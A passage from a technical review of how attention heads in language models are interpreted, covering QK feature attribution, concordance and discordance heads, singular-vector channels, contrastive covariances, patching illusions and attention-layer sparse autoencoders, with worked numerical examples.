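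Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers changed only the queries of some middle-layer heads. In the pair-by-pair analysis, the refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, though looking at features one at a time might suggest that it acts directly against it.

The account is less complete on the key side. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answer, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that information about harm may be spread over several features or layers.

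A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, raises a more general objection. When the options come before the question, the model can't mark an option as correct while processing it, because the question hasn't appeared yet. Yet some Llama 3 models answer well in either order. The post examines three combinations of model and question type with accuracy above 90% in both orders. In each, nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer whether the question came first or last. The post concludes that "correct answer" features can't be the main mechanism.

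This is a good argument against treating the feature as a general explanation of multiple-choice answering. It doesn't conflict with the World War II experiment, which used a different model and put the question first. A list of heads also can't show whether those heads responded to the same features in both orders, and the post acknowledges that two mechanisms could share the same heads. Comparing the heads' QK attributions in the two orders would test this more directly.

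### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

For yellow, the graph traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and for red, it traced "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the "banana" token, much of it from generic features, such as one for nouns after descriptors. The inputs differed slightly between the two prompts, but they didn't explain why one led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

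The explanation was that different heads carried the edges. The researchers call them concordance heads and discordance heads. Both types compare the color in the query with "banana" in the key, but they respond in opposite ways:

| Features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raise the attention score | Lower it |
| Red and banana | Lower it | Raise it |

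A concordance head that attends to "banana" outputs a signal that the property is plausible, while a discordance head that attends there outputs a signal that the statement is discordant. The comparison therefore happens in the attention scores, without the model first having to produce the answer "yellow". A graph with frozen attention patterns can't show this, because the colors affect the answer by changing where the heads attend.

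To test this, the researchers weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in these heads' queries on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type also flipped the answer.

Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks before the model accepts it, while one clear mismatch may be enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying.

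The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Here the query had a feature for numbers separated by 5, which raised the concordance heads' scores when the key was "5" and lowered them when it was "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model had calculated the sum first.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on learned features. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, similar content at the two positions raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. They don't yet know how many kinds of properties these heads can check, or exactly what information the OV circuit turns into a judgement about plausibility.

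### A head that avoids matches

Luger and colleagues' same-set suppression head, which attended from a country to the one foreign city in a list, also responds to mismatches. It behaved similarly with football players, attending from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid.

To find the reason, the researchers calculated the head's query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the averages. They then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, countries had an average similarity of 0.17 with their own cities. The head's query and key matrices changed this to −0.47 between queries and keys, while the similarity with foreign cities was about zero (0.01).

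Based on these figures, the head seems to attend to the foreign city mostly because the other cities have negative scores. Suppose the four domestic cities each have a score of −3 and the foreign one has a score of 0. If we ignore the other words in the sentence, the foreign city gets 1 / (1 + 4e⁻³) = 83% of the attention. A list of contributions to the foreign city's own score would not show why, because that score is zero.

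Suppression doesn't fully explain the head's behavior, however. In the text about Zambia where the head attended from "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", the strongest pair, an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key, raised the score. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with each of the other 51 African countries apart from Zambia, the median attention weight was 0.27, well above the weight for Zambia itself but far below the original 0.87. So a difference in country alone doesn't explain the strong attention from "Ivory Coast". Many of the head's examples in ordinary text also don't clearly fit the same-set description, and some have nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues think they have explained only part of what the head does.

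### Competition, distance and error

Competition between source positions, as in the foreign-city example, is hard to trace with this method. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every source position, including the negative ones, but someone has to look through them by hand to find the positions that matter. With two known candidates, j and m, one can apply the same expansion to the difference between their scores, since

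A_ij / A_im = exp(s_ij − s_im), with s_ij − s_im = x_iᵀ W_QK (x_j − x_m).

This shows why the head attended more to j than to m, but it doesn't help find m among thousands of tokens. Luger and colleagues note that by giving A a higher score than B, a head could attend to A whenever A is present and to B otherwise. They would not see such a rule because they have studied only one pair of positions at a time.

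Induction has the same problem when the current token has occurred several times, because each earlier occurrence is followed by a possible match. Saanum and Schulz (2025) show in *Not all induction heads are created equal* that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B use different strategies for attending to these candidates, depending on the context. A matching pair of features can explain why a head attends to such tokens, but not why it attends to one more than another if every candidate has the same pair.

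Distance complicates the pairs themselves. In a model with rotary position embeddings, the score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(i−j) W_K x_j,

where R_(i−j) rotates pairs of coordinates by angles that grow with the distance between the two tokens. Suppose a query feature and a key feature both give the vector (1, 0), and the rotation is 0.5 radians per token. Their interaction is 1 at a distance of zero, 0.07 at three tokens and −0.99 at six. The same two features can therefore attract attention at one distance and repel it at another. Real heads use many rotation speeds at once, and the slower ones change little over short distances. In *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a post that calculates these interactions for layer 13 of Gemma 2, they change with distance for this reason. Kamath and colleagues believe their method can be extended to all common forms of attention, but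 a single table of feature pairs is no longer enough.

Finally, some of the largest contributions may come from the error terms, which have no label. In the World War II example, the researchers wanted to know why the "correct answer" feature was active on 1945. The graph suggested that the feature combined information about that year with information about the end of the war, but error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens. In the harm experiment, Anthropic's researchers also found error terms that interacted with the refusal feature and couldn't fully explain them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small subspaces in which a head's queries and keys align.

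## Directions and subspaces inside a head

The feature pairs in QK attribution come from SAEs, whose errors can hide part of an attention score. Singular value decomposition needs no trained dictionary. It splits a head's weights into components that add up exactly to the original weights.

### A head as a sum of channels

Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of very simple ones. Each of these measures how far the input points along one direction, multiplies the result by a fixed strength, and produces an output along another direction. For a head's QK circuit, this gives

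W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, and therefore s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

The strengths σ_k are the singular values, and the directions u_k and v_k are the singular vectors. The u_k are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v_k. Each term is a rank-one channel that multiplies one number from the receiving position by one number from the source position. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 channels.

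Suppose a head has two channels with strengths 2 and 1. The receiving position has a value of 3 along u_1 and 1 along u_2, and the source position has a value of 2 along v_1 and −4 along v_2. The first channel adds 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 to the score and the second adds 1 × 1 × (−4) = −4, for a total of 8. To explain the high score, a researcher would look for the earlier components that wrote the 3 and the 2.

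The OV circuit splits in the same way, into channels that each read one direction at the source position and write another at the receiving position. But the first QK channel has no special link to the first OV channel. The head has only one attention pattern, so every OV channel moves its information with the same weight, whichever QK channel produced the attention.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

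A simpler idea would be to study the 64 coordinates of a head's queries and keys directly. The trouble is that many different sets of coordinates describe the same head. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix M, replace W_Q with M W_Q, and replace W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K. Every score stays the same, because

(M q)ᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ k = qᵀ Mᵀ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ k = qᵀ k.

For example, let q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1). The first coordinate contributes 3 to the score and the second contributes 2. If M adds the second query coordinate to the first, the query becomes (3, 2) and the key becomes (3, −2). The contributions are now 9 and −4. The total is still 5, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one breakdown over the other.

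| Unchanged by M | Changed by M |
|---|---|
| Attention scores and patterns | Single query and key coordinates |
| W_QK and its singular vectors | Angles between two queries |
| The part of the residual stream that W_Q reads | Principal components of a set of queries |

The singular vectors of W_QK are well defined, with two qualifications. Flipping the signs of u_k and v_k together leaves W_QK unchanged, so the sign of a measurement along one of them means little by itself. And if two channels have equal strengths, many other pairs of perpendicular directions would describe them equally well.

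Rotary position embeddings restrict M. The model rotates pairs of query and key coordinates before taking the dot product, so M must give the same result whether it acts before or after the rotation. If every pair rotates at its own speed, M can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. That leaves 64 free numbers in a 64-dimensional head, compared with 4,096 without rotary embeddings. Each pair can then be distinguished from the others, but the choice of axes within a pair is still arbitrary. The rotations don't affect values and outputs, so the choice of basis there is as free as before.

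### Following a signal from head to head

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used these channels to trace the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Their method needs neither altered prompts nor patching:

1. Run the model once and choose a head that puts more than half of its attention on one token.
2. Calculate each channel's contribution to that score. Discard as noise the largest group of contributions that adds up to zero or less.
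3. Measure how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions, at both the receiving and source positions.
4. At each position, keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total, and repeat the process from those heads.

If six channels contribute 6, 4, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the last four add up to −1, so the method discards them and keeps the first two. In practice, it usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 channels, and often only two or three. It also kept few channels on ordinary text.

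The channels each head used matched its known role. Head 4.11, a previous token head, relied mainly on one channel. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, used about six, which varied little between prompts. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, used a broad set, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

When Franco and Crovella used all 64 channels to trace which heads had contributed to the name movers' queries, so many heads scored highly that the known links didn't stand out. When they discarded the noise and used only the selected channels, head 8.6 stood out clearly.

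The new trace also followed the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. It showed that heads in the first layers write information at "Mary" that those keys use. It included head 2.8, which earlier studies had not discussed. This head attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

To check the trace, Franco and Crovella removed or doubled individual signals. With some exceptions, removing a signal lowered the logit difference and doubling it raised the difference. These changes typically altered the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1%. The trace covers only heads, and Franco and Crovella think their rule for separating signal from noise is probably too permissive. When they kept only the most frequent edges, 52% of the remaining heads were on Wang and colleagues' list, and they included 69% of the heads on that list.

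### A circuit for each prompt

A successor method, ACC++, also accounts for competition between positions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) define a candidate signal as what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. They estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then remove the most important candidates until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the graph. Because the method measures effects on the weight, it can include signals that lower the scores of competing tokens.

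Rotary embeddings would normally require a different matrix for every distance between tokens. ACC++ avoids this by applying a matching transformation to the residual stream vectors, so each head still has a single W_QK to decompose.

The graphs are much smaller than those of the method's immediate predecessor, ACC. For IOI, the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B. Most signals used a single direction. A language model wrote a short description of each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a language model also judged how well each description fit. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a description passes if it fits the strongest examples reliably better than random ones.

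ACC++ produces a graph for every prompt, so the researchers could compare IOI prompts that differed in wording and name order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small families, grouped by wording.

Many heads appeared in both of GPT-2's families, but the signals in name mover 9.9's query differed greatly between them. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" with the automatic description "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same signal at the final "to", and 9.9 attended from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals matched. When the answer came first, the signals had vaguer descriptions about repeated or parallel structure. A graph of whole heads would miss this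 difference because it would show 9.9 copying a name in both cases.

It is less certain that these are two different mechanisms. The query signals in the two families had a negative cosine similarity, which would also happen if a single direction encoded the position to avoid, with opposite signs for first and second. Wang and colleagues had already shown that the S-inhibition heads carry a position signal. But the families came from comparing which edges and directions appeared in each graph, and a change of sign alone need not alter those. The two families may share a position signal and also differ in some other ways.

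Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The components were largely the same, but some of the signals were specific to one language. Circuits differed more between more distantly related languages (correlation with genetic distance 0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

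ACC++ stops at MLPs. It can show that an MLP wrote a signal, but not what caused the MLP to write it.

### Several functions in head 9.6

*Beyond Components* starts from the whole model rather than from one attention score. It scales every singular direction of every QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small by a mask between 0 and 1. It trains these masks to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

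On IOI, the masks kept about 9% of the directions. The reduced model was right 70% of the time, compared with 79% for the full model, and its prediction matched the full model's in 77% of cases. On a task about choosing a larger number, the masks kept about 5% of the directions, but the predictions matched in only 33% of cases. A small set of directions can therefore reproduce much of a behaviour, but on some tasks the reduced model often predicts differently from the full model.

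Three of the directions with high masks in name mover 9.6 had a describable pattern:

- The first responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to later ones.
- The seventh separates names, with an average of 3.52, from action words such as "went" and "gave", with an average of −4.44.
- The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one prompt it measured 5.22 at the first "Kevin" and 2.07 at the second.

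*Beyond Components* presents these directions as independent computations that share a head. The evidence is clearest for the first direction, because that direction has nothing to do with names. It may be the head's idle behavior, since heads commonly attend to the first token when they have no useful information to move. The other two could well be parts of one function, such as finding a name to copy. *Beyond Components* acknowledges that it has no formal justification for treating singular directions as subroutines and has not established the causal role of each one.

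### Subspaces for categories and for binding

Contrastive covariance works the other way round. The researcher first chooses a property and then looks for the part of the query and key spaces that matches it. The method collects query–key pairs in which the property matches and others in which it doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. It averages the matrix q kᵀ over each group and subtracts:

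ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match].

Suppose queries and keys each have two coordinates. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second encodes something unrelated. The product of the first coordinates averages 1 for matching pairs and −1 for mismatched pairs, while the averages of the other coordinate products are the same in both groups. ΔC, the matrix of differences between the two groups' averages, therefore has a single non-zero entry, 2. In general, the singular vectors of ΔC give the relevant directions, and the number of large singular values gives the rank.

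*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* first tested the method on small attention heads trained to match known hidden variables. The method recovered the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the variables. When the head had too few, it compressed the variables into shared dimensions, and the method no longer recovered the ranks reliably.

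One of the same study's tests on Llama 3.1 8B used heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, needed only one direction, which gave a five-dimensional subspace. Swapping two items' key coordinates in this subspace moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention did not move, so the heads must use other information too.

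The other test concerned binding, which means keeping track of which things belong together. The prompts listed nine objects and their boxes and then asked, for example, which box the jam was in. A head can find the right box by the identity of the object or by its place in the list. The researchers separated the two:

| Information | Typical rank |
|---|---|
| Place in the list | 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | 9 or 10 |

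Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. A head-level study would have found that these heads attend to the right box, but not that two parts contribute to this. The breakdown also revealed mistakes that were not visible in the final attention pattern. In one example, information about the order of the list counted towards the wrong box.

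The method can also split each score into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder. If the two subspaces overlap, the split depends on which part one removes first. It also depends on the coordinates, because M changes which query directions are perpendicular. Rotary embeddings limit this problem in Llama, but rescaling separate pairs of coordinates could still change the figures.

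Another limitation is that researchers have to know what to look for. Even a correct subspace may not be the unit the model computes with. In the small test heads, each hidden variable had several independent coordinates, and the heads matched those coordinates separately.

### Comparing heads by their subspaces

The projection kernel compares whole subspaces and ignores how strongly a head uses each direction within them. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, apply it to the 64-dimensional subspace that an earlier head writes to and the one that a later head's query, key or value matrix reads from. They find the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. Then they look for the next pair, perpendicular to the first, and so on. The score is

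PK = Σ_k cos² θ_k.

Two identical subspaces in GPT-2 small score 64, and two perpendicular ones score 0. Two random subspaces score 64² / 768 on average, or about 5.3. The matrix M has no effect on the score, because it doesn't change which part of the residual stream a head reads.

Elhage and colleagues' composition score, by contrast, gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few strong directions can dominate. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the top pairs picked out heads with known roles, mostly from the IOI circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel scored 0.45 for query connections and the composition score scored 0.23. For key connections, they scored 0.45 and 0.35. For value connections, the projection kernel again scored higher than the composition score, but three other similarity measures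 outperformed both.

These comparisons rely on the IOI list, with the drawbacks already described. The more interesting result is head 4.7, which was not on the list. It had unusually strong overlaps with many earlier and later heads, and it attended mostly to its own position. Its role is still unclear, since information at a position can also reach later layers by staying in the residual stream.

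The projection kernel shows only which connections the weights favour. It doesn't show which tokens a head attends to, and some known IOI connections were missing even from a diagram of the 30 strongest overlaps for each of queries, keys and values. It also ignores how strongly a head uses each direction, so a direction that the head barely uses counts as much as its main one.

### Do singular vectors match the model's variables?

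Singular vectors are perpendicular by construction, while a model's features need not be. Suppose a head matches query feature a with key feature c, and b with d. All four are vectors of length 1, and the cosine similarity is 0.6 between a and b and also between c and d. Then

W_QK = a cᵀ + b dᵀ,

but its singular vectors point along a + b and a − b on the query side, and along c + d and c − d on the key side. The strengths are 1.6 and 0.4. A trace would report one channel for the sum of the features and another for their difference, although the head performs two separate matches.

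Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, argue that training tends to prevent this. They built a small model that learns its features and an attention head together. The features have to be easy to tell apart, and the head has to attend when certain pairs are present. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, the head's singular vectors lined up with all 20 pairs. The features in those pairs also became nearly perpendicular to the others, which reduced interference.

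The researchers gave each pair a different target strength. This probably helped, because equal strengths would have left the singular vectors undetermined.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella also proved a result for a head that has to match a single pair of features. If x is the query feature and the columns of X are all the features that can appear there, the trained singular vector points along (XXᵀ)⁻¹x. This is the same direction as x when the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise it tilts away from directions where many features lie, so the head detects x along a different direction. When they made the features in their small model about as uneven as they estimated GPT-2's to be, the average cosine similarity between the singular vector and the feature stayed above 0.75, which still allows an angle of about 40 degrees.

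The evidence from real models is indirect because nobody knows their true features. If singular vectors match features, a few channels should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. In the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, one to four channels were usually enough by the end of training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping their strengths the same removed the pattern. This shows that the computation depends on these particular directions, but not that each one corresponds to a single feature. That correspondence is most doubtful when a head has to match more features than it has dimensions. In the small model, most singular vectors still lined up with features in this case, but the least important features had to share singular vectors.

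### When a patch creates its own effect

Researchers often test a direction by patching it. If v has length 1, the patch replaces only the part of an activation that lies along v:

h_new = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v,

where h′ is the activation from another prompt. If the model's answer changes as expected, it seems natural to conclude that v carries the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

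Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the input were 5. The patch uses the information in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

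Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched for the signal about name position in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had not found this MLP important. The search used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that has the desired effect when patched.

| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
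|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly favored the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. But they regard the residual stream direction as a faithful representation of the position signal.

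An MLP in GPT-2 small is especially prone to this, because at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output of its output matrix. A head's output matrix maps 64 dimensions into 768, and all 64 affect the result. On any one prompt, though, some query dimensions have no effect on the attention pattern. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the pattern unchanged, so with 15 positions to attend to, at most 14 of the 64 query dimensions can affect it. A search for query directions on a narrow set of prompts could therefore run into the same problem.

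Singular-vector traces take their directions from the weights, so they are less exposed to the risks of searching for directions that change the answer. The masks in *Beyond Components* do use such a search, but they can only scale fixed directions and can't blend two of them into a new one.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next layer, so a good direction can have a large component with no effect there. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

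Wu and colleagues' main example is the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the genuine carrier of the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched along this part, the output rose from 1 only to 1.8, not to 5. The test for illusions would therefore reject the genuine direction as well.

This result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the patch changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this rescaling, but they expect it to make the discrepancy worse. The illusory direction also passes after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and both shortened vectors point along it. The copying network therefore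 can't show whether the test works.

Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the labels "genuine" and "illusory" are artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles. Their argument relies more on GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect there. Wu and colleagues treat a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as having found nothing. They point out that a shift in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. But that example starts from a logit difference of 0.02, whereas the average in IOI is about 3.5. Removing nearly half of that is a substantial effect, even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

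Wu and colleagues looked for the position signal inside the heads of layer 8. A direction in the layer's combined attention output changed about 48% of answers to the expected ones. A direction in any single head changed none, and one spanning heads 8.6 and 8.10, the two S-inhibition heads in that layer, changed fewer than 20%. They conclude that the signal is spread across the heads. The measure counts only changed answers, so a head that shifts the logits only part of the way scores zero. Single heads may therefore still carry some position information, but the result suggests that a direction confined to one head can be too small a unit for this signal.

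## Features of what attention writes

An SAE trained on a whole attention layer can more easily handle a signal spread over several heads, because one feature can draw on any combination of heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small. Their unit of analysis is a direction in the joint output of the layer's heads.

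### Joining the heads' results

Kissane and colleagues take each head's 64-entry average of values, before the output matrix W_O acts on it, and join the averages from all 12 heads end to end. The SAE learns to approximate the resulting 768-entry vector r as a sum of features.

They expected that an SAE trained on the layer's final output would find the same features, since W_O is linear. But the final output adds the heads together, while r keeps them separate, with the first 64 entries belonging to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. Each feature's direction in r therefore splits into 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice divided by the sum of all 12 lengths roughly measures how strongly that head writes the feature.

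The training is otherwise standard. Most of the dictionaries have 24,576 features, but those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. On average, between 3 and 21 features are active at a token, depending on the layer. To measure how much information the SAEs lose, the researchers replaced one layer's output with its reconstruction and scored the result on a scale where 0% is as bad as setting the output to zero and 100% is as good as the original. The scores ranged from 76% to 99% across layers.

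Two of the researchers also inspected 30 random features per layer and judged about 80% of them interpretable. The share ranged from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in several other layers. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 is wide, from 41% to 77%.

### Dividing a feature among heads and positions

A feature's activation is a weighted sum of the entries of r, passed through a ReLU. Before the ReLU, one can split that sum exactly. Let w^h be the slice of the feature's encoder weights that reads from head h. At position i, the sum is

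Σ_h w^h · r_i^h + bias = Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h (w^h · v_j^h) + bias.

The first form has one part per head. The second also splits each head's part among the source positions j, using the attention weights A_ij and the values v_j. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

Take a layer with two heads and a text with two source tokens, "Which" and "pass". Suppose the value at "Which" is worth 4 to the feature in head A and 2 in head B, and the value at "pass" is worth 0 in head A and 1 in head B. Head A attends to the two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and head B with weights 0.5 and 0.5. The contributions are then:

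| | From "Which" | From "pass" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.75 × 4 = 3 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 3 |
| Head B | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With a bias of −1.5, the feature's activation is 3. The table accounts for everything except the bias, but it takes the attention weights as given.

One can repeat the procedure by splitting the value at a source token into residual stream features, finding the earlier attention layers that wrote them, and splitting those layers' outputs in turn. Kissane and colleagues tried this on "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The top feature in layer 10 received 0.52 from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". Tracing back from "is", they reached a layer 2 feature that marks a token as following "Dave". Earlier work with ACDC had also found that information about the name passes through "is", but had not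 identified what the heads wrote there.

### Induction, short contexts and long contexts

Kissane and colleagues found three families of features in every model they examined, and they studied one example of each in detail in a two-layer model.

The feature in the induction example predicts "board". In a text that contains "blackboard" and later "black", it is active on the second "black". It was inactive after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", even though the model confidently predicts "board" there, but it became active when the researchers added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. It therefore isn't simply a feature for expecting "board". One induction head, 1.6, accounted for 94% of the variance in the heads' contributions.

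One long-context feature, for example, is active throughout texts about pets. A single head can produce most of such a feature by attending to earlier words like "dog" and "veterinary".

The short-context example is a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variance in its contributions. Across all heads together, "Which" tokens explained over half the variance, and over 95% when the feature's activation was above 2. A researcher studying heads one at a time would have found three partial contributions and might not have connected them.

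This doesn't settle whether the model uses the feature as a single unit. The heads' attention patterns differ somewhat. In a text with two questions, one head attended mostly to the latest "Which", while another split its attention about equally between both occurrences. The SAE may have found a single feature that the heads build together, or it may have added up several similar ones.

In GPT-2 small, the features often match roles that researchers had already given to heads. Features that predict a name from the text draw mainly on name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and features that lower the logit of an earlier token draw mainly on head 10.7, the copy suppression head. Some features were surprising, such as one in layer 9 that predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half". This prediction depends on two conditions at once, a number and the word "and", so one would expect an MLP to make it.

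### Ten features for every head

Kissane and colleagues also used the weight shares to survey GPT-2 small's 144 heads. For each head, they listed the ten features with the largest share of their weights in that head, and one of the researchers looked for a common theme.

| Result for the top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Exactly two themes | 4 |
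| Anything else | 118 |

The estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic comes from counting every head outside the first row. Kissane and colleagues call it a lower bound because a head with ten related features could still have a second role, which a single unrelated feature would be enough to show.

That argument depends on the list of features being accurate and on the annotator being able to tell which features are related. If the eight heads with minor exceptions have one role each, the figure falls to 85%. The figure also depends on the choice of categories. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text and raise the logits of related words, but the topics differ, so the annotator counted the head as polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be a general context head with a single role. Luger and colleagues faced the same problem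 with the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

For one head, ablation provides evidence that doesn't depend on features. The list for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. The researchers wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

The survey also helped explain why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. The features of head 5.1 tended to be active when at least the last two tokens had occurred together before, while those of head 5.5 usually needed only one matching token. Tests on the heads themselves confirmed this difference. In ordinary text with a longer match, head 5.1 put an average of 0.55 of its attention on the token that induction would predict. When the researchers replaced the earlier of the matching tokens,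 so that only one still matched, the average fell to 0.05 for head 5.1 but was still 0.43 for head 5.5. The features led to a better description of the two whole heads, which remained useful units of analysis.

### Before or after "and"

The induction heads in the IOI circuit send a position signal to the name movers through the S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after), so the signal can't be the absolute position of the name. But they kept the distance between the two "Johns" constant, so the signal could still be that distance.

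Kissane and colleagues studied the question using the features of layer 5, which contains induction heads. They first checked whether the SAEs kept the information the task needs. For layers 1 to 6, replacing the attention output with its reconstruction left the average logit difference about the same. The reconstructions of layers 0, 7 and 8 lowered it, and those of the last layers raised it but distorted the model's other predictions. The SAEs were therefore good enough for studying the induction heads, but not for tracing the whole circuit.

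Hundreds of layer 5 features were active at the second "John" in at least one prompt. Setting each to zero in turn showed that only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. The same three stood out when the researchers patched features only into the values of the S-inhibition heads. All three are active on repeated words, and which ones matter depends on the order of the names:

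- In "John and Mary … John", the important features are active on a repeated word that came before "and" the first time.
- In "Mary and John … John", the important feature is active on a repeated word that came after "and" the first time.

This suggested that the signal records which side of "and" the name was on. The researchers tested this without using any features. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They defined 0% as the logit difference with both outputs set to zero.

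The first set of altered prompts kept the side of "and" the same but changed almost everything else. It used different names and added text at the start, such as "It was a nice day", and between the two mentions of the repeated name. Still, 93% of the logit difference remained, which rules out the distance between the two mentions as the main signal.

It doesn't rule out a signal such as "this was the first name in the sentence", because the order of the names also stayed the same. The second set of prompts addresses this by changing a single word:

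| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference remaining |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
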